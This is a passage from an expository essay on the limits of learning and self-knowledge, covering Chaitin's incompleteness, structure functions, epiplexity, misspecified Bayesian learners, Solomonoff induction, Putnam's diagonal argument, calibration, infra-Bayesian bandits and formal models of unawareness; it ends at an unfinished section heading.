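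Raatikainen's most striking objection is that the bound depends on the choice of programming language. He measures complexity by a program's place in a numbered list of programs. For any chosen system, he puts at number 0 a program that searches the system's proofs for a string with a complexity above 0 and prints the first one it finds. If it found one, that string would have complexity 0, so a sound system contains no such proof, and its bound is 0. If the list is built around a strong set theory, the bound is 0 for weak arithmetic as well. With a different list, the bound can be as large as we like.

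Raatikainen admits that these lists are bizarre but denies that any list is the natural one. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) makes the same point about single strings, whose complexity can take almost any value if someone designs a language for the purpose. Markus Müller tried to remove this dependence with a special probability distribution over all computers. He proved that no such distribution exists, and he suggests in his abstract, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), that every other attempt must fail too.

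Chaitin responded by fixing one language and counting. In *How to Run Algorithmic Information Theory on a Computer*, he reports that a constant which for all he knew might have been 10<sup>99</sup> turned out to be 140. This makes the theory concrete, but the language is no less arbitrary, and Chaitin calls the choice among his languages partly a matter of personal taste.

Raatikainen's own account of where the bound comes from also has a gap. He identifies the bound with the first program on the list that never stops but that the system cannot prove never stops. However, the system might still be able to prove that this program would print only "123" if it did stop, in which case the program would not block proofs about other strings. His argument against reading the bound as a measure of strength does not depend on this identification. Porter (2021) continues the debate in *Revisiting Chaitin's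 Incompleteness Theorem*, considering a new way to vindicate Chaitin's claims using later extensions of the theorem.

The theorem holds in all of these languages, so each system still has a bound. The objections count only against using the size of that bound to measure how much the system knows.

### The ideal split between pattern and noise

The coin model splits a record into bias and tosses, but a record may contain patterns of other kinds. In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a split that takes account of every pattern a program could describe. A model is now any finite set *S* of strings that contains the record *x*. Its cost, *K*(*S*), is the length of the shortest program that lists the set, and picking out *x* from the set takes about log₂|*S*| further bits. The *structure function* gives the smallest possible remainder when the model may cost at most α bits:

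$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}.$$

Suppose the 1,000 tosses have no pattern apart from the number of heads. If we ignore the small fixed overhead of the programs, three of the possible models compare as follows.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 tosses | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All strings with exactly 700 heads | about 10 | 876 | 886 |
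| The record alone | about 886 | 0 | 886 |

The first 10 bits of the model shorten the remainder by 124 bits. Each further bit shortens it by only one, so those bits only record noise. The ideal split uses the shortest model that gives the lowest total for model and remainder together, which here is the set of strings with 700 heads.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, prove that for any limit α on a model's complexity, the model within that limit that leaves the smallest remainder fits the record about as well as any other. The margin of error grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. The result holds for each individual record, even if the true source is not among the models considered, a guarantee that the single-coin forecaster's method lacks. They also show that the curve can take almost any shape, so some records have no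 good model unless α is very large.

No program can compute the structure function. It reaches zero when α is within a fixed distance of *K*(*x*), so a program that computed it could estimate *K*(*x*) to within a fixed margin. A short program could then find and print a string whose complexity is above a million bits, which is Berry's paradox again.

A system can still approximate the function from above by running all programs in parallel, noting each set that contains the record, and lowering its estimate whenever it finds a better set. But it generally can't tell whether the latest estimate is final. The quality of the fit is even harder to estimate, because no procedure can approximate it steadily from above or from below. Vereshchagin and Vitányi think this matters little, because we want to find the best model, not measure how good it is. But an inquirer who wants to know whether something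 is missing needs that measurement.

### Noise for one observer, pattern for another

Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on how long a program may run, which matters for the output of a pseudorandom generator. The generator is a short program that stretches a short random input, called a seed, into a much longer string. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output has very low complexity, because the generator and the seed together reproduce it. But finding the seed by trial and error could take up to 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, or about 10<sup>77</sup>.

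A generator is secure if no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell its output from coin tosses noticeably better than chance. Formally, a reasonable time is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A program written for another purpose can serve as a test. For example, if a sorting program took measurably longer on pseudorandom numbers than on truly random ones, its running time would distinguish the two, and the generator would not be secure. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, although modern cryptography depends on them.

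For an observer without the seed, these data are noise in practice. Finzi and colleagues build this into the two-part code by limiting the computing time. They consider programs *P* that assign probabilities to the possible data *X* and run within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where |*P*| is the program's length and the second term is the average cost of the data under it. The length of the winning program is the *epiplexity* of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"), and the average cost is their *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity therefore measures the structure that an observer with limited time can use, and the entropy measures what still looks random. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

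The main experiment by Finzi and colleagues uses cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify one. They trained language models to predict, from a random row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later. They could not search through all programs, so they estimated epiplexity from the networks' training. Roughly, the more a network's errors fall during training, and the longer they keep falling, the more structure it has learned.

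Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state, so 48 steps only shift the row. The networks learned this quickly, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress, so entropy was maximal and there was almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide in partly predictable ways. The networks' errors on it fell slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

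More computing power can also make structure disappear. In a second experiment with rule 54, epiplexity at first rose with the computing budget for networks that predicted the final row directly. Beyond a certain budget, networks that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly, while those that predicted the final row directly needed more regularities to make up for the steps they could not run. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a similar effect in simulated markets, where the structure in the price paths can collapse once the observer receives the simulator's code.

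The estimates are rough. The simpler of the two methods is not rigorous and usually gives figures several times higher than the stricter one, although the two mostly rank data sets similarly. The result for rule 30 also depends heavily on the kind of observer. An ordinary program that contains the rule can predict the final row without error after only 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates. The networks' training curves did not show that the row was predictable, because a network trained on real coin tosses would also have made no progress.

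## A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses omit the truth

The training curves for rule 30 did not show which patterns the networks were able to learn. A Bayesian learner makes this explicit. It starts with a hypothesis class and gives each hypothesis *h* a weight *w*(*h*), its prior probability. When data *x* arrive, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to those data, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

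$$w(h\mid x)=\frac{w(h)\,P_h(x)}{\sum_{g} w(g)\,P_g(x)}.$$

The new weights are the posterior probabilities. The learner predicts the next observation by taking the average of its hypotheses' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. A hypothesis that starts with weight zero stays at zero whatever the data are, because zero times anything is zero.

### Confidence in the least bad hypothesis

Suppose the bridge jams on 80 percent of weekdays and 10 percent of weekend days, which makes 60 percent overall. A learner considers only two coins, with biases of 0.5 and 0.6. If the bridge jams on exactly 600 of the first 1,000 days, the odds on the second coin grow by a factor of

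$$1.2^{600}\times 0.8^{400}\approx 5.6\times 10^{8}.$$

The learner is now almost certain of the second coin, although both hypotheses are false. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on whichever hypotheses are closest to the true source. A hypothesis is close if a code based on it needs few more bits per observation than a code based on the truth. Here a code based on the 0.6 coin needs a total of about 0.97 bits per day, and one based on a source with separate chances for weekdays and weekends needs 0.65. If the learner had given that source a prior weight of one in a billion, the source would typically have overtaken the coin in about three months.

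When two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the learner can be just as confident yet keep switching between them. Suppose the coin is fair, but the learner considers only 0.3 and 0.7 as the probability of heads. After 516 heads in 1,000 tosses, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, the odds on 0.7 have grown by a factor of (7/3)<sup>32</sup>, or about 600 billion. If tails later pull ahead by the same margin, the odds will favour 0.3 just as strongly, and the lead will change infinitely often if the tosses never end.

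Averaging over the hypotheses is also not always the best way to use a class that omits the truth. The 2016 paper *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* describes a class of models for which every Bayesian average can fall behind the best model by a fixed amount per observation. With another predictor, the shortfall per observation can shrink to zero.

### A mixture of every computable source

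Perhaps the learner should include every hypothesis. If the true source has prior weight *w*, the learner's weighted average over all hypotheses gives any data at least *w* times the probability that the true source gives them. Encoding the data with the learner's predictions therefore takes at most log₂(1/*w*) more bits than encoding them with the true source's probabilities. For a weight of one in a million, that is about 20 extra bits in total, however long the data run. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, also shows that the learner's predictions almost certainly converge to those of the true source.

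In 1964 Solomonoff proposed averaging over all computable sources, meaning those for which a program can calculate the probability of any finite string. Programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so each source can receive a positive weight, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The mixture covers coin flips, weekend patterns, rule 30 and every pseudorandom generator. The method assumes that the source is computable, which nobody can establish in advance.

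No program can compute a mixture this broad. Doing so would require a list of exactly those programs that always deliver a probability, and no program can produce that list. Leonid Levin therefore widened the class to include programs that may stop producing output at some point. This larger class can be listed, and it contains its own mixture. For any string, a program can produce estimates that rise toward the probability this mixture gives it. But a prediction is one such probability divided by another. Both estimates keep rising, so their ratio can move either way, and nobody can tell how close it is to its final value.

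### Putnam's argument

In 1963, Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument to show that no computable learner can eventually detect every computable pattern. His target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which sought formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reports that Putnam understood Carnap's project as the search for a universal learning machine. Putnam thought such a machine should both be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern.

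Take Laplace's rule, which sets the probability that the next digit is 1 at

$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{trials}+2},$$

where a success is a 1. This is the Bayesian prediction for a learner that considers coins of every bias and initially favours none of them. Let it predict 1 whenever this probability is at least a half, and otherwise 0. Now choose each digit to be the opposite of the prediction.

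| Trial | Ones so far | Probability of 1 | Prediction | Actual digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2/5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3/6 | 1 | 0 |

After any even number of trials, half the digits are ones, so the learner gives a 1 probability exactly 1/2 and predicts 1. The next digit is 0, which lowers the probability below 1/2, so the learner then predicts 0. The data therefore keep alternating 0, 1, 0, 1, and every prediction is wrong. Under Laplace's rule, encoding the first 1,000 digits takes about 1,005 bits, slightly more than the 1,000 bits needed if they are treated as tosses of a fair coin. The learner never learns the pattern because, under each of its hypotheses, the order of the digits doesn't affect their probability. It would have the same posterior after 500 zeros followed by 500 ones.

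The construction works on any computable learner. Each digit of the sequence is one to which the learner, given the digits so far, assigns a probability of at most a half. The learner therefore needs at least one bit for every digit. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can produce it by running the learner. Adding a hypothesis of strict alternation would let Laplace's learner predict the alternating sequence, but the enlarged learner would fail on a different one.

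A learner can fail this way even if nothing in the world reads its predictions, because the bad sequence exists whether or not anyone calculates it. For Laplace's rule, the sequence is a simple alternation, like day and night. For a more elaborate learner, it may be so intricate that no natural process is likely to generate it. So Putnam's argument rules out a universal computable learner, but we can't use it to estimate how often a good learner will fail in practice.

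Sterkenburg considers whether Levin's version escapes by requiring less than full computability, and finds that it does not. Suppose the learner sees ones until it gives the next 1 a probability above a half, then sees a 0, and this process repeats. The probability always passes a half eventually, because an endless run of ones is a computable pattern. If a program could approximate the predictions from below, it could find each point where this happens, so the whole sequence would be computable. The learner would then be badly wrong infinitely often on a sequence it is supposed to learn.

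Someone could still stop the calculation after a fixed time and use the current estimate, but Putnam's original argument applies to the resulting computable learner. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal for some choice of universal machine, so the advice to approximate the ideal gives little guidance. He concludes that it's more useful to ask which assumptions a method makes and what data they suit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), a paper on computable inductive logics, continues work on these limits.

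### Why the learner does not expect to fail

A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains after 30 percent of its 30 percent forecasts, 70 percent of its 70 percent forecasts, and so on. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proved that a coherent Bayesian, one whose probabilities obey the usual laws and who updates by Bayes' rule, is certain of being well calibrated. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error of each forecast is zero, so by the law of large numbers the forecaster is certain that its errors will average out to zero in the long run.

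On the alternating sequence, Laplace's learner is as badly calibrated as it could be. Whenever it gives a probability of exactly 1/2, the next digit is 0, and whenever it gives less, the next digit is 1. But its prior gives probability zero to the set of all sequences on which its calibration fails. It also cannot correct its forecasts after looking at its record without becoming incoherent, as Dawid observed. A prior calibrated on every possible sequence would remove the conflict, but Dawid doubted that one existed, though he did not rule it out.

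Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, shows that for any prior, the true chance of rain can depend on the forecast *x* so that the two never agree. For example, the chance could be *x* + 1/2 when *x* is at most 1/2, and 1 − *x* when it is higher. It then rains on 80 percent of days with a forecast of 0.3, but on only 20 percent of days with a forecast of 0.8. The drivers at the bridge also react to the forecast, but their reaction changes gradually, so one forecast, 0.6, comes true. The function in this example can avoid a fixed point because it jumps at 1/2.

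Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found a way around this in 1998 by letting the forecaster choose its forecasts partly at random. Each day's outcome may depend on the forecaster's method and on everything that has happened so far, but it must be fixed before the random choice. If the forecaster picks randomly between 49 and 51 percent, for example, the outcome can't depend on which one it picks. Foster and Vohra proved that such a method can be almost perfectly calibrated, with probability close to 1, for any sequence of outcomes fixed in this way. However, the guarantee doesn't cover drivers who read the published forecast before they set out. Calibration is also a weak standard. A forecaster that gives 50 percent every day is perfectly calibrated on 0, 1, 0, 1 even if it hasn't noticed the alternation.

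### When failure is typical

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, considers a learner that sees an endless sequence digit by digit and has to judge whether it is periodic, meaning it repeats some finite block forever. No finite amount of data settles the question. The learner could give half its prior to the hypothesis that the digits come from a fair coin and divide the other half among all periodic sequences, with 9/10 of that half for the first on a list, 9/100 for the second, and so on.

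Some digit sequences keep this learner undecided forever. While the digits follow a periodic sequence, the coin's weight (before rescaling) halves with every digit and that sequence's weight stays the same, so the probability of "periodic" eventually exceeds a half. If each digit then contradicts the most likely periodic sequence not yet ruled out, the total weight of the periodic sequences falls by a factor of about nine or more each time. The coin's weight only halves, so the probability of "periodic" drops below a half again. Repeating these two steps gives a sequence on which the probability crosses a half infinitely often.

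Belot shows that such sequences are typical in a topological sense. Suppose two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a sequence. The second player can always keep the learner from ever settling by adding, at each turn, one block that pushes the probability above a half and another that pushes it below. Mathematicians call a set of sequences *residual* if the second player can force the sequence into it, and they regard everything outside the set as negligible. But the learner assigns probability zero to the whole set of sequences on which it fails.

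Belot acknowledges that any method that is open-minded about this question fails just as widely. He objects that a Bayesian must be certain of succeeding. Someone who picks a prior for good reasons may still suspect that it will fail, but every prior for this problem gives failure a probability of zero. Forbidding open-minded priors does not help, because Belot proves in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on typical sequences.

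But topological typicality is an odd guide to what will happen. In the same game, the second player can, on each turn, add enough ones to bring their share of the digits above 90 percent, then enough zeros to bring it below 10 percent. So a typical sequence has no long-run frequency of ones, which nobody expects of a coin. Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue on similar grounds that Belot's conditions are self-defeating, because they require extreme prior opinions about long-run frequencies. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot never endorsed conditions that strong, and that his argument has a more compelling version. *Pride and Probability* finds that convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several natural classes of problem, but that every sufficiently complex class contains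 problems for which it is not.

Adam Elga pointed out that a Bayesian can be modest by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. According to *Deceptive Credences* (2020), this kind of modesty also allows for learners that converge to certainty in a falsehood. However the dispute over typicality is resolved, Laplace's learner still fails on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and rules out its own miscalibration in advance.

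### Leaving room for something else

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that a learner should add a *catch-all* hypothesis, which states only that none of the others is true. This reserves some prior probability for omitted hypotheses, but Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the data under the catch-all, which its definition does not supply. Suppose a learner assigns a prior of 0.9 to the 0.6 coin and 0.1 to the catch-all, and its 1,000-day record has probability 2<sup>−971</sup> under the coin hypothesis. The catch-all's posterior is less than one in a billion if the record has probability 2<sup>−1000</sup> under it, but almost 1 if that probability is 2<sup>−650</sup>.

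Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016) therefore leave the catch-all's probabilities open. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, it takes part of the catch-all's weight, and the learner works out how well the new hypothesis would have predicted the old data. Until then, the learner can compare the hypotheses it has stated, but it cannot tell how probable any of them is overall. The method does not generate new hypotheses, so it depends on an account of how awareness grows.

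Another repair is to test the model from outside, by checking whether any of its hypotheses fits the data. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi (2013) defend such checks as an essential part of Bayesian statistics. For a coin of bias *q*, neighbouring digits differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most a half. In 1,000 alternating digits, all 999 neighbouring pairs differ, so a statistician who counts the changes will reject every coin, whatever its bias.

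But someone first has to think of counting changes, and running many tests produces false alarms. With 100 independent tests that each wrongly reject a true model 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63 percent. Bayes' rule also gives the learner no way to act on a failed test, because it only moves weight between hypotheses already in the class. To act on one, the learner has to change its prior after seeing the data, which gives up the coherence that Dawid's theorem assumes.

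### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. A hypothesis might say that every second digit of a sequence is 1 and make no claim about the rest. A learner that discovers this pattern can predict half of the digits correctly, even if something reads its guesses and makes each of the remaining digits the opposite of what it guessed. Formally, such a hypothesis is a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions, where convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The learner assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set and prepares for the worst of them.

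Kosoy set out a simple version of the learning problem in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). In each round, the learner chooses an action *x*, and an adversary then picks any distribution *P* that the true hypothesis *h* allows for that action. The learner observes an outcome *y* drawn from *P* and receives a reward *r*(*x*, *y*). The most it can secure per round, if it knows *h*, is

$$V_h=\max_x\ \min_{P\in h(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)].$$

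*Regret* is the gap between this amount, summed over all rounds, and the learner's expected total reward. The guarantee is that regret per round shrinks towards zero. The learner may still do much worse than someone who knew what the adversary would do.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working learner of this kind. In one of their examples, the chance that a slot machine pays out can change every round, but it stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The learner always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average win rate of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first machine keeps paying more, because an adversary could have arranged those results to lure it into switching.

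In the main experiment, one machine gives a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, but in risky worlds the better machine occasionally takes away 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian learner does not estimate how likely a risky world is. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6. An ordinary Bayesian learner that put the chance of a risky world at 1 percent had a median regret of about 610, while one that correctly put it at 99 percent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian's caution made it do worse, with a median regret of 39.6 compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior.

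The experiment shows the value of caution when a prior is badly wrong. It does not test what happens when a hypothesis is missing, because both learners had risky worlds in their hypothesis class from the start. Aryal and colleagues concede that their regret bounds grow in proportion to time, so the bounds do not guarantee that regret per round vanishes.

Better bounds exist in theory, but a learner may need an impractical amount of computation to achieve them. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a case in which it does not. In this case, each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the action to the average outcome, and the reward is also linear. The paper's learner runs in polynomial time, and its regret after *T* rounds grows only as √*T*, apart from constants and logarithms. It doesn't have to learn the whole truth even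 about the part that its hypotheses describe, because possibilities that the adversary never uses do it no harm. But several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves them unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

The learner also still needs a weaker form of realizability, in which the class must contain a true partial hypothesis. This is easier to satisfy because a partial hypothesis can be true without being complete. A learner could even include the hypothesis that anything may happen, which cannot be false but guarantees only the reward that some action would bring in the worst possible world. For the bridge, the hypothesis that the chance of a jam always lies between 10 and 90 percent covers both the quiet weekends and the drivers' reaction to the forecast. But a learner relying on it can only choose a plan that works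 tolerably well at both extremes.

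## An agent reasoning about what it is unaware of

A learner that prepares for the worst can protect itself against what its hypotheses leave out without forming any beliefs about the omission. Economists and logicians have asked whether an agent could also know that it is missing something. They usually work with a *state-space model* of knowledge, which starts from a set Ω of states, each a complete description of how things might be. An event is the set of states in which it happens. If *P*(ω) is the set of states that an agent considers possible when the true state is ω, the agent knows an event *E* in the states

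$$K(E)=\{\omega : P(\omega)\subseteq E\}.$$

Suppose it may or may not be raining, and there may or may not be a football match, which makes four states. Ann can see the weather from her desk but hasn't looked up the fixtures. In a rainy state she considers both rainy states possible, so she knows that it is raining, but she does not know in any state that there is a match. Since *K*(*E*) is a set of states, it is also an event, and *K* can apply to it again. If ¬*E* stands for all the states outside *E*, then *K*¬*K*(match) is the event that Ann knows that she does not know there is a match. This event contains all four states, so Ann is aware of this ignorance in every state.

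Three rules for *K* matter below. *Truth* requires *K*(*E*) ⊆ *E*, so that the agent knows nothing false. *Monotonicity* requires that if *E* ⊆ *F*, then *K*(*E*) ⊆ *K*(*F*), so that an agent who knows something also knows what follows from it. *Necessitation* requires *K*(Ω) = Ω, so that the agent always knows that some state is the true one. Monotonicity and necessitation hold automatically when *K* comes from a set of possible states, as above.

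### Truths that cannot be known

In *Blindspots* (1988), the philosopher Roy Sorensen studied propositions that can be true but that a particular person cannot know. An example is "it is raining and Ann does not know it", which may be true on a day when her blinds are down. Let *R* be the event that it is raining. If Ann knew the whole proposition, then by Monotonicity she would know both halves. Knowing the first half puts her in *K*(*R*), and knowing the second half puts her, by Truth, in ¬*K*(*R*). No state belongs to both, so

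$$K(R\cap\neg K(R))=\varnothing.$$

Bob, who is standing in the rain and can see Ann's closed blinds, can know that it is raining and that Ann does not know it. Tomorrow, Ann can know that it rained today without her knowing it. If she opens the blinds now, she learns that it is raining, and the proposition that it is raining and she does not know it stops being true. Unlike the knower paradox, the argument that Ann cannot now know this proposition needs no sentence that refers to itself.

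Frederic Fitch published a result in 1963 that covers everyone at once. Let *Kp* now mean that somebody knows *p* at some time, and let ◊ mean "it is possible that". Suppose that every truth can be known, but that some truth *p* is never known by anyone. Then "*p*, and nobody ever knows *p*" is also true, so it must be possible for somebody to know it. But the argument about Ann shows that this is impossible. So there is no such *p*, and

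$$\forall p\,(p\rightarrow\Diamond Kp)\;\vdash\;\forall p\,(p\rightarrow Kp),$$

which means that if every truth can be known, every truth is known. Since people will surely never know some truths, there must be truths that they cannot know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability*, Fitch got the earliest version of the proof in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom historians have since identified as the logician Alonzo Church.

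The result is awkward for antirealists, who hold that every truth can be known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Williamson calls it an embarrassment to them but not a paradox, because their view is not part of common sense. Robert Nozick and others denied that someone who knows a conjunction must know both of its parts, but the encyclopedia credits Williamson with showing that versions of the argument work without that step.

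An example makes Fitch's result less mysterious. Suppose nobody counted the cars that crossed a bridge on 3 March 1950, and nobody will ever work out the number. Then one of two propositions is an unknowable truth: "the number was even and nobody ever knows it" or "the number was odd and nobody ever knows it". Anyone standing at the bridge could have counted the cars, so only the combination of the fact with everyone's ignorance of it is unknowable. People can narrow the unknowable truth down to these two candidates because they already have the concepts of a car and an even number.

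### Why ordinary models leave no room for unawareness

Unawareness goes further than ignorance, because someone who is unaware of a possibility not only does not know whether it is true but does not have it in mind at all. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, take an example from Hart, who was planning a house and failed to foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wanted it. He did not know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say he knew that he did not know about them.

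Economists had hoped to represent such cases by allowing *P* to be irregular. In one example, a dog barks if a person breaks into a house (state *a*), a cat howls if a dog gets in (state *b*), and there is silence if neither happens (state *c*). Sherlock Holmes concludes from the silence that there was no intruder, but Watson draws no conclusion and still considers all three states possible. In *a*, the bark tells Watson that there was a human intruder. In *b*, the howl tells him that a dog got in, so he knows that he doesn't know of a human intruder. In *c*, he doesn't know of a human intruder and doesn't know that he doesn't know, which looks like unawareness.

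A problem arises when Watson reasons about his own unawareness. On this definition, *c* is the only state in which he is unaware of the human intruder, so being unaware of the intruder is the same event as *c*. But Watson never knows that *c* is the true state, and he always knows that he doesn't know it. He therefore has some knowledge about his own unawareness of the intruder. Dekel and colleagues grant that he might know there is *something* he is unaware of, but find it unreasonable that he should be aware of exactly what it is.

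Let *U*(*E*) be the event that the agent is unaware of *E*. Dekel and colleagues lay down three conditions on *U*, which they call plausibility, KU introspection and AU introspection:

- An agent who is unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that it does not know *E*. So *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*¬*K*(*E*).
- An agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event. So *KU*(*E*) = ∅.
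- An agent who is unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of *E*. So *U*(*E*) ⊆ *UU*(*E*).

These are enough for the proof:

$$U(E)\subseteq UU(E)\subseteq \neg K\neg K(U(E))=\neg K(\Omega).$$

The first step is the third condition, and the second step applies the first condition to the event *U*(*E*). By the second condition, *K*(*U*(*E*)) is empty, so its complement is Ω, which gives the last step. An agent that is unaware of anything therefore doesn't know Ω, the event that holds in every state. Under necessitation the agent always knows Ω, so it is never unaware of anything. Under monotonicity alone, an agent that is unaware of one thing knows nothing, because every event is a subset of Ω and knowing any event would mean knowing Ω.

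Dekel and colleagues give up both rules and construct a consistent example with three states. But the agent in this example is aware of some events without knowing even trivial truths about them, such as "if there was an intruder, there was an intruder". If being aware of an event requires knowing such truths about it, an agent that is unaware of even one event is unaware of every event.

Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, deny that the theorem shows what people have taken it to show. They distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that there is no reason to think ordinary state spaces fail for two of them. The theorem depends on all three conditions. As Dekel and colleagues note, Watson satisfies the first two, so anyone willing to give up the third can keep the ordinary model. But the third condition is hard to give up for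 the blind-spot problem, because Hart had not thought of city regulations and so could hardly have thought about his failure to think of them.

### States with a smaller vocabulary

In the ordinary model, each state is both the analyst's description of the world and the agent's. Dekel and colleagues suggest separating the two descriptions, because an agent who is unaware of football matches should consider possible only states in which the question of a match doesn't arise. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops this idea for several agents with many state spaces, one for each vocabulary.

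With two propositions, "rain" and "match", there are four vocabularies. Leaving aside what the states record about Ann's own knowledge, they produce nine states.

| Vocabulary | Match | No match | Question does not arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and match | rain, match; dry, match | rain, no match; dry, no match | |
| Match only | match | no match | |
| Rain only | | | rain; dry |
| Neither | | | the empty description |

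The event "match" consists of the three states in the first column. Its negation consists of the three states in the second column, and the remaining three belong to neither. Suppose the true state is "rain, match" and Ann has never heard of football. The only state she considers possible is "rain" in the rain-only space. This state does not belong to the event "match", so she doesn't know that there is a match. It doesn't belong to the event that she lacks this knowledge either, because that event also contains only states that specify whether there is a match. So she doesn't know that she doesn't know, which makes her unaware of the match. She still knows that it is raining.

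All three conditions hold here, along with Truth, Monotonicity and Necessitation. The problematic proof still starts the same way, but the complement of an impossible event about matches is now the trivial event "there is a match or there isn't", which contains only the states whose vocabulary includes matches, rather than all of Ω. Ann fails to know this event exactly when she is unaware of matches, so the proof now shows only that she is unaware of matches when she is unaware of them.

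With several agents, the smaller spaces also represent what one person thinks about another's awareness. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, the owner of a firm is aware of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible innovation, and the buyer is aware of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. The example shows that rational people who are never certain of anything false can trade because they value a firm differently. The usual theorems rule out such trade when everyone shares one state space.

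The analyst can see from the table what Ann is missing, but Ann's own space contains only "rain" and "dry", and nothing in it suggests that a richer space exists.

### Knowing that there is something without knowing what

People often do suspect such gaps. A family doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist knows that the specialist is aware of treatments that the doctor has never thought of. The doctor cannot name one, because naming it would require being aware of it. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, built a logic for this case. It extends an earlier one by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, in which an agent explicitly knows a formula if the formula is true in every state it considers possible and the agent is also aware of it. Write *X* for "the agent explicitly knows that" and *A* for "the agent is aware of". Halpern and Rêgo added variables that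 range over formulas, which separates

$$X\,\exists x\,\neg A\,x \qquad\text{from}\qquad \exists x\,X\,\neg A\,x.$$

The doctor satisfies the formula on the left, which is true when the agent knows there is something it is unaware of. The formula on the right would be true only if there were a specific formula that the doctor knew he was unaware of. Because of the extra variables, no program can decide for every formula whether it is valid, although a program can eventually confirm each valid one.

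Under the standard assumptions, an agent in this logic could not be unsure whether it was aware of everything. Every world had the same vocabulary, and the agent was aware of the same formulas in every world it considered possible, so "I am aware of every formula" was either true in all those worlds or false in all of them. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) fixed this by letting the vocabulary differ from world to world. Ann, who is aware only of rain, can now consider two worlds possible, one whose vocabulary contains just "rain" and one with a further term *q*. She is aware of everything only in the first, so she can be unsure whether she is aware of everything.

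To Ann, *q* is only a label. Replacing it with another unused label would change nothing she knows, so she can represent that something is missing without representing what it is. She may still know something about what is missing, for example that Bob knows a truth of which she is unaware. Halpern and Rêgo observe that someone who collects enough partial information of this kind can eventually describe the missing concept and name it, but they leave open how that happens.

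The logic shows that such knowledge is consistent, but it doesn't explain how anyone acquires it. The doctor bases it on the specialist's long training and better results. An inquirer with nobody to compare itself with would need other grounds.

### Beliefs after a new possibility appears

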